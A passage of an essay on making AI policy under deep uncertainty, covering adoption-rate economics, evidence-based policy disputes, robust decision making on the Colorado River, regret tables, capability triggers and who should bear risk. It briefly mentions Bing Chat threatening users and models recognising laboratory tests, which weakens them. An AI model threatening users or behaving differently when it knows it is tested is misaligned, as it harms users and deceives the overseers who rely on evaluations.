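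A law is usually easier to reverse than the publication of a model's files, because a legislature can repeal it. But Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect, and that governments have been bad at predicting what rules they will need. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Their warning is a good reason to delay detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to delay a reporting requirement that costs little and that the legislature can end when it chooses.

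### How fast should a risky technology spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. The model's main assumption is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few industries have switched, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

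In their numerical example, an industry should switch when:

*N* − *O* > *μλη*[*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *N* and *O* are the industry's output with the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the growth rates of those outputs. The chance that a disaster is coming at all is *μ*, its arrival rate would be *λ*, and the chance that the industry can't switch back is *η*. The damage is *δ* times the output, and society discounts the future at rate *ρ*. The left side is the industry's gain this year from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology if the disaster strikes.

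Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual, starting with the least dangerous uses and usually speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent yearly loss that starts at $1 has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Fast growth also makes a short delay less harmful, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

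Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it will arrive in 20 years on average. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. These dates are sensitive to the assumptions. With a discount rate of 5% instead of 4%, the same equation gives about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so in this example the faster technology is fully adopted sooner. If the discount rate stays at 4% but the initial chance of disaster is 2%, the figures are about 14 and 23 years. They chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, the sort of number that forecasters' critics distrust most.

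The finding that companies will adopt the technology too fast depends less on these numbers, because it requires only that companies bear less than the full damage from a disaster. A tax could slow adoption. If the technology is most profitable in the industries where it is most dangerous, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping it out of those industries until the risk seems low enough.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

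In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) assumes that regulators discover harms only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Waiting alone would therefore not reveal the danger. In the example of the company's model, a regulator who ignored what could be learned from use would approve the model only if the chance of danger were below 25%. If a year of use would reveal any danger and the company could then withdraw the model, approval would be worthwhile up to a 40% chance of danger.

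A partial release can be best if the model can't be withdrawn. Suppose the company gives it to a share *x* of users in the first year, and the chance of finding out if it is dangerous is also *x*. On Gans's assumptions, the expected value in millions of dollars is 20 + 80*x* − 60*x*². This peaks at about $47 million when *x* is two-thirds, compared with $40 million for a full release and $20 million for none.

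AI regulators can test a model's hacking abilities before anyone uses it, but they may need years of use to find out whether chatbots harm schoolchildren's learning. By then, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, schools might be unable to give the chatbots up. Laboratory tests are also less reliable when models recognise them, which strengthens Gans's case for small, closely watched releases. The same reasoning doesn't support publishing a model's files, because a company can't watch or limit what people do with them afterwards.

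*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. It proposes a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology by each date, which the regulator revises as it learns more. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would proceed if it controlled the technology itself. The company may go more slowly, and might choose to do so if it knows something worrying.

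They prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows, but it still needs its own estimate of the danger. The proof also assumes that the company gains when society gains, even if it cares too little about harm, so the guarantee doesn't cover a company that would profit from a disaster.

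### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work, so the "evidence dilemma" involves both kinds of irreversibility. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. They called for research on how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies and for a plan setting out how policy should respond to different findings.

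Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can prevent governments from getting that evidence. Companies control much of the information and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to study than others, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect the harms that are harder to study.

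Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to for-profit companies. A note added later said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

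The two sides are closer than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive limits, but they think poor evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 such rules that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one. California and New York have since passed transparency laws. Bommasani and a larger group have also recommended more disclosure, monitoring of AI's effects after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

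They still disagree about how much evidence should justify a burdensome restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is limiting the open release of models, which would impose a definite loss on the people who use those models, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. They think a government has to be able to explain such a sacrifice to the people who make it, and that it can't do so with a speculative probability.

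Process rules are easier to justify, although Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the rules' drawbacks negligible. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but a thorough outside assessment can occupy several experts for months. The power-grid example shows how a regulator could judge whether a rule is worth its cost. If there is an 80% chance that an attack would come before the evidence, waiting has an expected cost of $66.4 million, so the regulator should spend $60 million on new equipment now. If an incident-reporting rule cut that chance to 40%, the expected cost of waiting would fall to $39.2 million, which is $20.8 million less than the equipment. The rule would be worth adopting if it cost less than that difference, even though it wouldn't prevent any attacks.

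## How can policy be made without relying on a forecast?

In the power-grid example, the regulator needed to know how likely it was that an attack would come before the evidence did. Often nobody can estimate that with any confidence. Analysts of deep uncertainty therefore start with the possible policies and look for the conditions in which each would fail. This still takes some foresight, though less than forecasting does.

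### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision making, which has four steps:

1. Propose several policies and agree on what counts as acceptable performance.
2. Simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. Find the conditions that separate a policy's successes from its failures.
4. Revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and test them again.

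The US Bureau of Reclamation recently used the method to plan how to run the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs. The river supplies about 40 million people, and several agreements for managing it in dry years expire in 2026. Hydrologists expect the river to carry less water in future, but they don't know how much less and don't agree on the probabilities. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency compared its options ("DMDU" stands for decision making under deep uncertainty).

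The agency combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures. It simulated every option in all of them, from 2027 to 2060. It measured an option's robustness by the percentage of futures in which the option met a goal, such as keeping the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. If the lake falls 10 feet below that, its dam can no longer generate electricity.

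An algorithm then searched for the river conditions that best predicted failure. One option, called "Supply Driven", was likely to miss the Lake Powell goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during its driest decade. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) In the driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, the average was 11.8 million. Planners could see, without estimating the probability of any future flow, that the option would probably fail unless the coming decades were wetter than the recent past.

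The result also suggested how to revise the option, which limited cuts in water deliveries to 2.1 million acre-feet a year. The water scientist Brad Udall told Sentinel Colorado that with a limit of 3 or 4 million, it would perform much like two of the other options. But the Bureau of Reclamation's draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), warns that even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs if the river becomes critically dry.

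Robust decision making requires a model of what each policy would do in each future, even though it doesn't require a forecast of the river. Engineers understand quite well how water moves through a system of dams, but nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law would affect AI companies, criminals and foreign governments. Analysts could run several rival models and look for policies that do acceptably well in all of them, but they would learn little if every model left out the same important effect.

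The method did not settle the political dispute either. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) reports that by August the seven states that share the river still had not agreed on how to run the reservoirs. A simulation can show how much water use will have to fall, but not who should take the cuts.

### Three AI policies in three futures

A regulator can do a simple version of this analysis by hand. Suppose it is choosing between light rules, staged licensing (companies must pass new tests before each increase in capability) and a pause in developing more capable models. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of dollars.

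| | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 20 | 100 | −100 |
| Staged licensing | 15 | 70 | −20 |
| Pause | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any of the policies would achieve in that future. For example, if progress is fast and safe, light rules might bring $100 billion and staged licensing $70 billion, which would give staged licensing a regret of $30 billion. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

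| Regret | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged licensing | 5 | 30 | 20 | **30** |
| Pause | 15 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Staged licensing wins, although it is not the best policy in any of the three futures. Maximin would select the pause, because the worst result of a pause is 0, compared with −20 for staged licensing. The two rules differ because maximin does not count the $90 billion that a pause would forgo if AI turned out to be safe.

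The winning policy also depends on which futures the regulator includes. For example, someone could add a catastrophe in which light rules lose $1,000 billion, staged licensing loses $300 billion and a pause loses nothing.

| Futures included | Light rules | Staged licensing | Pause | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100 | 30 | 90 | Staged licensing |
| Without "fast and dangerous" | 0 | 30 | 90 | Light rules |
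| Without "fast and safe" | 100 | 20 | 15 | Pause |
| All three and the catastrophe | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | Pause |

Each of the three policies can therefore come out best without any change to the payoffs in the original table. A lobbyist who wanted a particular policy would only have to argue about which futures were plausible enough to include.

### Do probabilities come back in?

Leaving out a future amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so critics can fairly say the method hides judgements of likelihood instead of avoiding them. The same problem affects the percentages in the Colorado analysis. Suppose option A succeeds in 90% of wet futures and 30% of dry ones, and option B succeeds in 70% of wet futures and 45% of dry ones. If half of the 1,200 futures are dry, A scores 60% and B scores 57.5%. If three-quarters are dry, A scores 45% and B scores 51%. The Bureau of Reclamation says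 its scores are for ranking the options and are not probabilities of success, but the ranking can also change with the mix of futures.

Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports that experts and water managers disputed the mix, complaining that the agency's flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring.

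Defenders of robust decision making reply that they can bring in probabilities at the end, once they know which ones would affect the decision. Suppose the regulator gives slow progress a one-in-three chance. Staged licensing then has the highest expected value if the chance of the "fast and dangerous" future is between about 20% and 54%. Light rules are better below that range, and a pause is better above it. Experts whose estimates range from 25% to 45% can therefore recommend the same policy without settling their disagreement.

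Planners have used this approach for the Colorado River too. In 2015 the researcher Evan Bloom extended an earlier study that had tested strategies in 23,508 futures. He found that if a severe decline in the river's flow was at least about 30% likely, the projects under consideration would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as water markets or new technologies. Officials could then debate whether the probability was above 30%, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

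The failure point of 11.9 million acre-feet also depends less on the mix of futures than a success rate does, because it describes the conditions under which an option fails rather than how often it fails.

Mathematically, much of robust planning is the same sensitivity analysis a Bayesian would do. But the order of the steps matters in practice, because people who have to agree on probabilities first may never get as far as comparing policies. Neither method can test a policy in a future that nobody has imagined.

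### Starting from a best guess

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, in which the analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each policy would miss that minimum. The most robust policy is the one that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the best estimate of the chance of an attack is 3%, and the regulator will accept any release that doesn't lose money in expectation. The table shows three ways of releasing a model, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

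| | Benefit | Damage from an attack | Expected value at 3% | Breaks even at | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | −250 |
| Release with safeguards | 30 | 400 | 18 | 7.5% | −90 |
| Small trial | 7 | 100 | 4 | 7% | −23 |

A full release looks best if the chance of an attack is exactly 3%. Info-gap theory favours the release with safeguards, because that option remains acceptable until the chance reaches 7.5%. That margin seems worth giving up $2 million in expected value.

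The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich calls info-gap theory "voodoo decision theory". He objects that the search starts from an estimate that is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty, and moves outwards from there. In the example, the small trial ranks below the release with safeguards because 7% is less than 7.5%, but if the true chance is 30%, the trial loses only about a quarter as much as the release. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a form of maximin applied to the area around the estimate. Ben-Haim maintains that it is not a worst-case analysis, because the aim is to find acceptable results.

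Ben-Haim's supporters answer that people have to start from their best estimate, and that it helps to know how large an error they can tolerate. This defence is good when the estimate is probably off by a factor of two, but poor for extinction from AI, where informed people's estimates differ a hundredfold or more. In those cases, the regulator needs to compare policies across the whole range of estimates.

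### Acting now and adjusting later

A government can plan to change its policy as conditions change. In an adaptive pathway, the approach Dutch flood planners use, it takes a few steps now and decides in advance what to watch (the signposts) and what readings will start the next steps (the triggers).

The earlier Colorado study simulated managers who each year checked the levels of Lake Powell and Lake Mead and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the managers started the next project on a list that included desalination and water recycling. Keeping the current system worked badly in dry futures, and building everything at once wasted money in wet ones. These adaptive strategies did reasonably well in both, though they spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

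In August 2026 the Department of the Interior adopted an adaptive framework for the real river. The framework sets broad limits for ten years, and the department expects to issue new operating rules within them every two years. This lets the department respond to the weather and gives the states a chance to reach a deal.

But officials can watch the right signposts and still respond too weakly, as the Colorado River's recent history shows. They adopted special rules for low reservoirs in 2007 and supplemented them in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but the reservoirs kept falling. By August 2026 Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held only 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. The department concluded that its earlier actions had not been robust enough.

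For AI, the greater danger is responding too late. Suppose a country needs a licensing law in force by the time AI can complete software tasks that take a person 40 hours, and passing the law takes 21 months. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it will double three times while the law is being passed, so legislators have to start when AI can complete tasks of 40/2³, or 5, hours. If the doubling time is only three and a half months, it will double six times, and they have to start at 40/2⁶ hours, or about 38 minutes, a level OpenAI's o3 passed in 2025.

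In general, if a capability doubles every *d* months, a response takes *L* months, and the response must be ready when the capability reaches *T*, the trigger has to be no higher than:

*T* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

An adaptive pathway therefore still depends on a forecast of the speed of change, even if it doesn't need a date for AGI. The best remedy is to shorten the response time. If the legislature passes the law in advance and the regulator can activate it with an order that takes three and a half months, the trigger can be as high as 20 hours even at the faster rate. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They recommend starting immediately and prioritizing measures that governments can carry out quickly.

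### If-then commitments

AI companies' safety frameworks contain a simpler kind of trigger, the if-then commitment. A company promises to adopt certain safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Nobody has to predict when that will happen, but the company has to know in advance which capabilities are dangerous, how to detect them and which safeguards will work. Its tests may also miss the capability, for the same reasons that capability scores are poor measures of risk.

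*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also points out that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a company's threshold, and that competition makes the promises hard to keep. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to verify and enforce the commitments, but many governments lack the expertise and legal powers to do so.

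Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that automatically set off a policy response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts disagreed about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody could have specified beforehand. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that prompt governments to reassess their plans. For example, governments should revisit any plan that assumes slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

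Reassessment has its own weakness, because officials under pressure can reassess indefinitely. A regulator could combine the two approaches by making a temporary safeguard start automatically when the trigger is met and requiring any official who lifts it to explain why publicly. Nobody would have to argue for the safeguard before it started, and it would last only a few weeks if the trigger turned out to be meaningless.

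### Preparing for crises nobody has predicted

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the UK government's register of risks. The government was right to expect a pandemic, but its plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms, which happened with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to argue that governments should build abilities that would help in many crises instead of planning in detail for the most likely one. Military planners call this capability-based planning, where "capability" refers to what the government can do, not what an AI system can do.

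They started with four groups of AI crises: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios within each group, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, which gave them 28 scenarios. They also listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

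For each scenario, the researchers judged whether a capability would apply, whether a government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might do to others. They had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so their results mainly show what the method can do.

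Coordinating government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. A government could therefore start with these before deciding how cautious it wants to be. But the ranking changed when only decisive capabilities counted. Coordinating institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use met it in 32%, the highest share.

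In the pilot, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally had to be prepared in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If each of 12 necessary capabilities had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all of them would be ready is only 28%. Partial preparation may therefore achieve much less than it seems to. Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding now which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis, a first step that requires few resources.

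Planners don't need probabilities for this, but they do need a good set of scenarios and a fair idea of which responses would work. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. Mengesha and colleagues admit that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting, and they try to make the bias visible by stating which features they vary. Their method also doesn't show when to pay for a capability that only some futures would require.

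### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction forecasts as a basis for policy, proposed an alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to focus on resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for defenders, such as programmers who could use AI to find flaws in their own software.

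Many of these measures would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Better software security protects hospitals from ordinary criminals as well as from advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and the open release of models, so that society doesn't depend on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. But they acknowledge that some measures of this kind could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

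Resilience therefore also depends on a prediction, that harm will arrive slowly enough, or in small enough pieces, for people to recover and learn from it. Recovery is possible after a cyberattack on a hospital, which can restore its records, but not after human extinction. Supporters of stricter controls could accept most of the resilience measures and still reject open release, which nobody can undo. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that restricting powerful models to a few companies is also dangerous, because a single theft or failure could then do enormous damage.

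### What forecasters can still contribute

The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues proposes keeping forecasts but using them for scenario planning, in which people prepare for several detailed futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan in this way. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and that the government is not prepared for. Deciding whether a scenario is plausible still means judging its likelihood, but much less precisely than choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

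They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack at 20% under light rules and 19% under staged licensing. The risk is large, but licensing would hardly reduce it. If the panel instead said 4% and 1%, the risk would be smaller and the case for licensing stronger. A minister who heard only the first number in each pair might conclude that the case for licensing was stronger in the first example.

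Different policies can also respond to different evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI systems can demonstrably do, because a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can depend on changes in jobs and wages. But unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to build, so governments have to prepare them before job losses appear. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, even well-prepared programmes might be too small.

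Finally, the review calls for structured disagreement instead of consensus. Experts should say whether they disagree about facts, theories or values, because each calls for a different response. A regulator can commission a trial to settle a dispute about facts. If experts have different theories of how fast AI will improve itself, the regulator can ask each side to predict what will happen over the next year. Neither trials nor predictions will settle a disagreement about values.

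## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose the regulator knew that a model's chance of contributing to the billion-dollar cyberattack was exactly 3%. A regulator who counts only dollars would approve a release worth $50 million, because the risk is below the break-even point of 5%. A regulator who thinks attacks on hospitals are twice as bad as their dollar cost would count the damage as $2 billion. That lowers the break-even point to 2.5%, so this regulator would refuse the release. Even a perfect probability can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give harm to hospitals.

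### How much evidence is enough?

Value judgements also affect the evidence itself. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid them, because no amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

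Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Let *p* be the probability that a drug is safe, *a* the harm from wrongly accepting it and *r* the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting the drug does less expected harm than rejecting it if (1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, or equivalently if *p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability over 50% is enough. If wrongly accepting the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a scientist needs to be more than 99.9% sure that it is safe.

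Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, disputed the story and said the disaster had been impossible. If Compton did use that limit, he was willing to accept up to about 7,000 expected deaths on behalf of 2.3 billion people who knew nothing about the risk.

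The standard reply came from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in 1956. He thought scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses, because scientists can't foresee every use of a result and so can't say how bad a mistake would be. On this view, a forecaster can tell a regulator that the probability of harm is 3% without knowing how much risk the regulator will accept.

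Rudner had already considered this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. But a person can be 70% confident of rain without accepting any further claim about the 70%. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's later defenders haven't refuted Jeffrey either.

A better answer starts with how scientists arrive at their probabilities. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discussed an experiment that exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours. Each time, they had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a risk. Calling a doubtful growth harmless could leave people unprotected,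 and calling it cancer could lead to needless regulation. AI testers face the same choice when a model completes most of a cyberattack and they have to record the attempt as a success or a failure.

*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) extends Rudner's argument to the formats advisers must use to report their results. For example, the IPCC reserves "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. A climate scientist whose estimates run from 60% to 75% has to decide whether overstating or understating the danger would be worse.

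This does not mean that scientists should decide how much risk society accepts. When a result depends on a choice they made, they can often report it under each option. If the estimated chance of an attack is 2% when testers count partial successes as failures and 6% when they count them as successes, the regulator can see that the decision depends on the classification. But scientists make far too many small choices to report them all this way, so they still have to judge which ones matter.

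### Who gains and who faces the risk?

Adding up risks and benefits can hide the fact that they go to different people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this objection in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He pointed out that doctors weigh a treatment's risks against its benefits for the same patient, whereas risk analysts let one person's gain outweigh another's loss.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs a dam more efficiently and saves each of a million electricity customers $60 a year. It also creates a 1% yearly chance of a flood that would cost each of the 20,000 people in a town downstream $50,000. The town gets its electricity elsewhere.

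| | People | Expected effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity customers | 1,000,000 | +$60 | +$60 million |
| Townspeople | 20,000 | −$500 | −$10 million |
| Everyone | 1,020,000 | | +$50 million |

The total is clearly positive, but the townspeople gain nothing. Hansson thinks each person has a right not to be put at risk, unless the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The dam fails this test, whereas driving can pass it, because drivers endanger one another but all of them get to travel.

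Defenders of cost-benefit analysis answer that the customers could pay each townsperson $500 and still be $50 better off. Even without payments, people who lose from one project may gain from the next, so a government that always chooses the largest total may leave nearly everyone better off. Ignoring totals can also lead to more deaths. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year by moving its safety spending to the measures that saved the most lives per dollar. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that many of the environmental rules in such comparisons had never taken effect.

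This defence works only if the winners actually compensate the losers or the losers change from one project to the next. With AI, neither seems assured, and nobody can compensate people killed in an attack. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report, concluded that the risks are particularly acute for already minoritised groups, and that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

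Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combines the two approaches in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Under its ceiling, an industrial activity should not normally give any member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, however large the total benefits. Below the ceiling, companies must keep reducing the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth. The ceiling gives each person some of the protection Hansson wanted, and the second rule keeps the useful part of cost-benefit analysis.

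The HSE's ceiling would be hard to apply to extinction from AI, even if the forecasts were reliable enough to compare with it. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is under the ceiling, and the AI experts' 3% averages about 1 in 2,600, which is over it. But the HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 people intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and a limit for one that kills everybody would presumably be far lower.

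### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think forecasts of extinction are such beliefs, so a government can't use them to justify restricting AI. They ask for less justification for milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

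It is less clear whether a government also needs such reasons to permit a risk, because permitting something doesn't usually force anyone to do anything. If a government had to convince every reasonable person that a new product was safe before allowing it, that requirement would be nearly as strict as the most extreme precautionary principle.

But the people who face the risk haven't agreed to it either. A government that permits a dangerous release leaves them exposed, and it will arrest them if they break into the data centre to stop it. The belief that a model is safe enough is also one that reasonable people can reject. Liberal states routinely restrict people's freedom to endanger others, so a developer can't assume that the burden of proof falls on everyone else. Permitting a release and restricting it both need public reasons, and the reasons for permitting it need to be stronger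 when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies and other private decision-makers. This exception is hard to defend, because a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and goes ahead exposes everyone to that risk based on a forecast it doesn't have to justify to anyone.

One proposal is to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the proposal asked whether the policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high, which seems a fair addition. The public needs evidence to check either condition, and it doesn't have much. The White House hasn't published its testing framework, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

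### What wider participation can correct

Some scholars want the public to help assess the evidence as well as hear the reasons for a decision. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) that ordinary expert review is not enough when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called work on such problems post-normal science and proposed an "extended peer community", in which people affected by a decision help judge the quality of the evidence and contribute their own evidence, such as local knowledge.

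Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, showed what local knowledge can add. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills, and the government banned sheep sales for three weeks. Scientists expected the contamination to fall by then, but some restrictions lasted until 2012. In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne described how the scientists had relied on data from clay soils, which hold caesium, although the hills were mostly acid peat, from which grass keeps absorbing it. The scientists also tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots. Farmers warned them that hill sheep don't thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Consulting the farmers from the start could have improved the experiment, but it might not have corrected the forecast, because they didn't know how caesium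 behaves in peat.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, called for "technologies of humility" in a 2003 article of that name. She meant ways of making decisions that take the limits of prediction seriously. She suggested that experts and citizens discuss how to frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who wins and loses, and how society can learn from experience.

How people frame AI risk strongly affects policy. A regulator who thinks AI safety means keeping weapons from terrorists will test models for that, and may never check whether AI systems wrongly report workers for misconduct. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that what people present as objective risk depends on choices about what to name, measure and address. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare texts from a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants faster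 progress and researchers who focus on present harms. They think all three texts make AI's future seem more fixed than it is, which narrows the policies that governments consider. But they studied only one text of each kind, so they can't show how much these stories influence officials.

Participation can correct a badly framed question or reveal a group the experts forgot, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the chance of an attack is 3% or 0.3%. A panel of citizens who all hear the same briefing will share its mistakes, just as experts do when they rely on the same test.

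### Experts are more hopeful than the public

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. It found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect, but only 42.0% of the public did. Experts and the public differed more on whether AI would make people better at difficult decisions, which 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected. About two-thirds of both groups thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

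Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI, or because many of them work on it. The second explanation can't fully account for the difference, since superforecasters, who mostly don't work on AI, were the most hopeful. Asking whether AI's overall effect will be positive also mixes a forecast with a value judgement. Two people who expect the same medical advances and the same loneliness can disagree about whether the overall effect is positive. The regulator has good reason to prefer experts' forecasts of what AI will do, but not their judgements about whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

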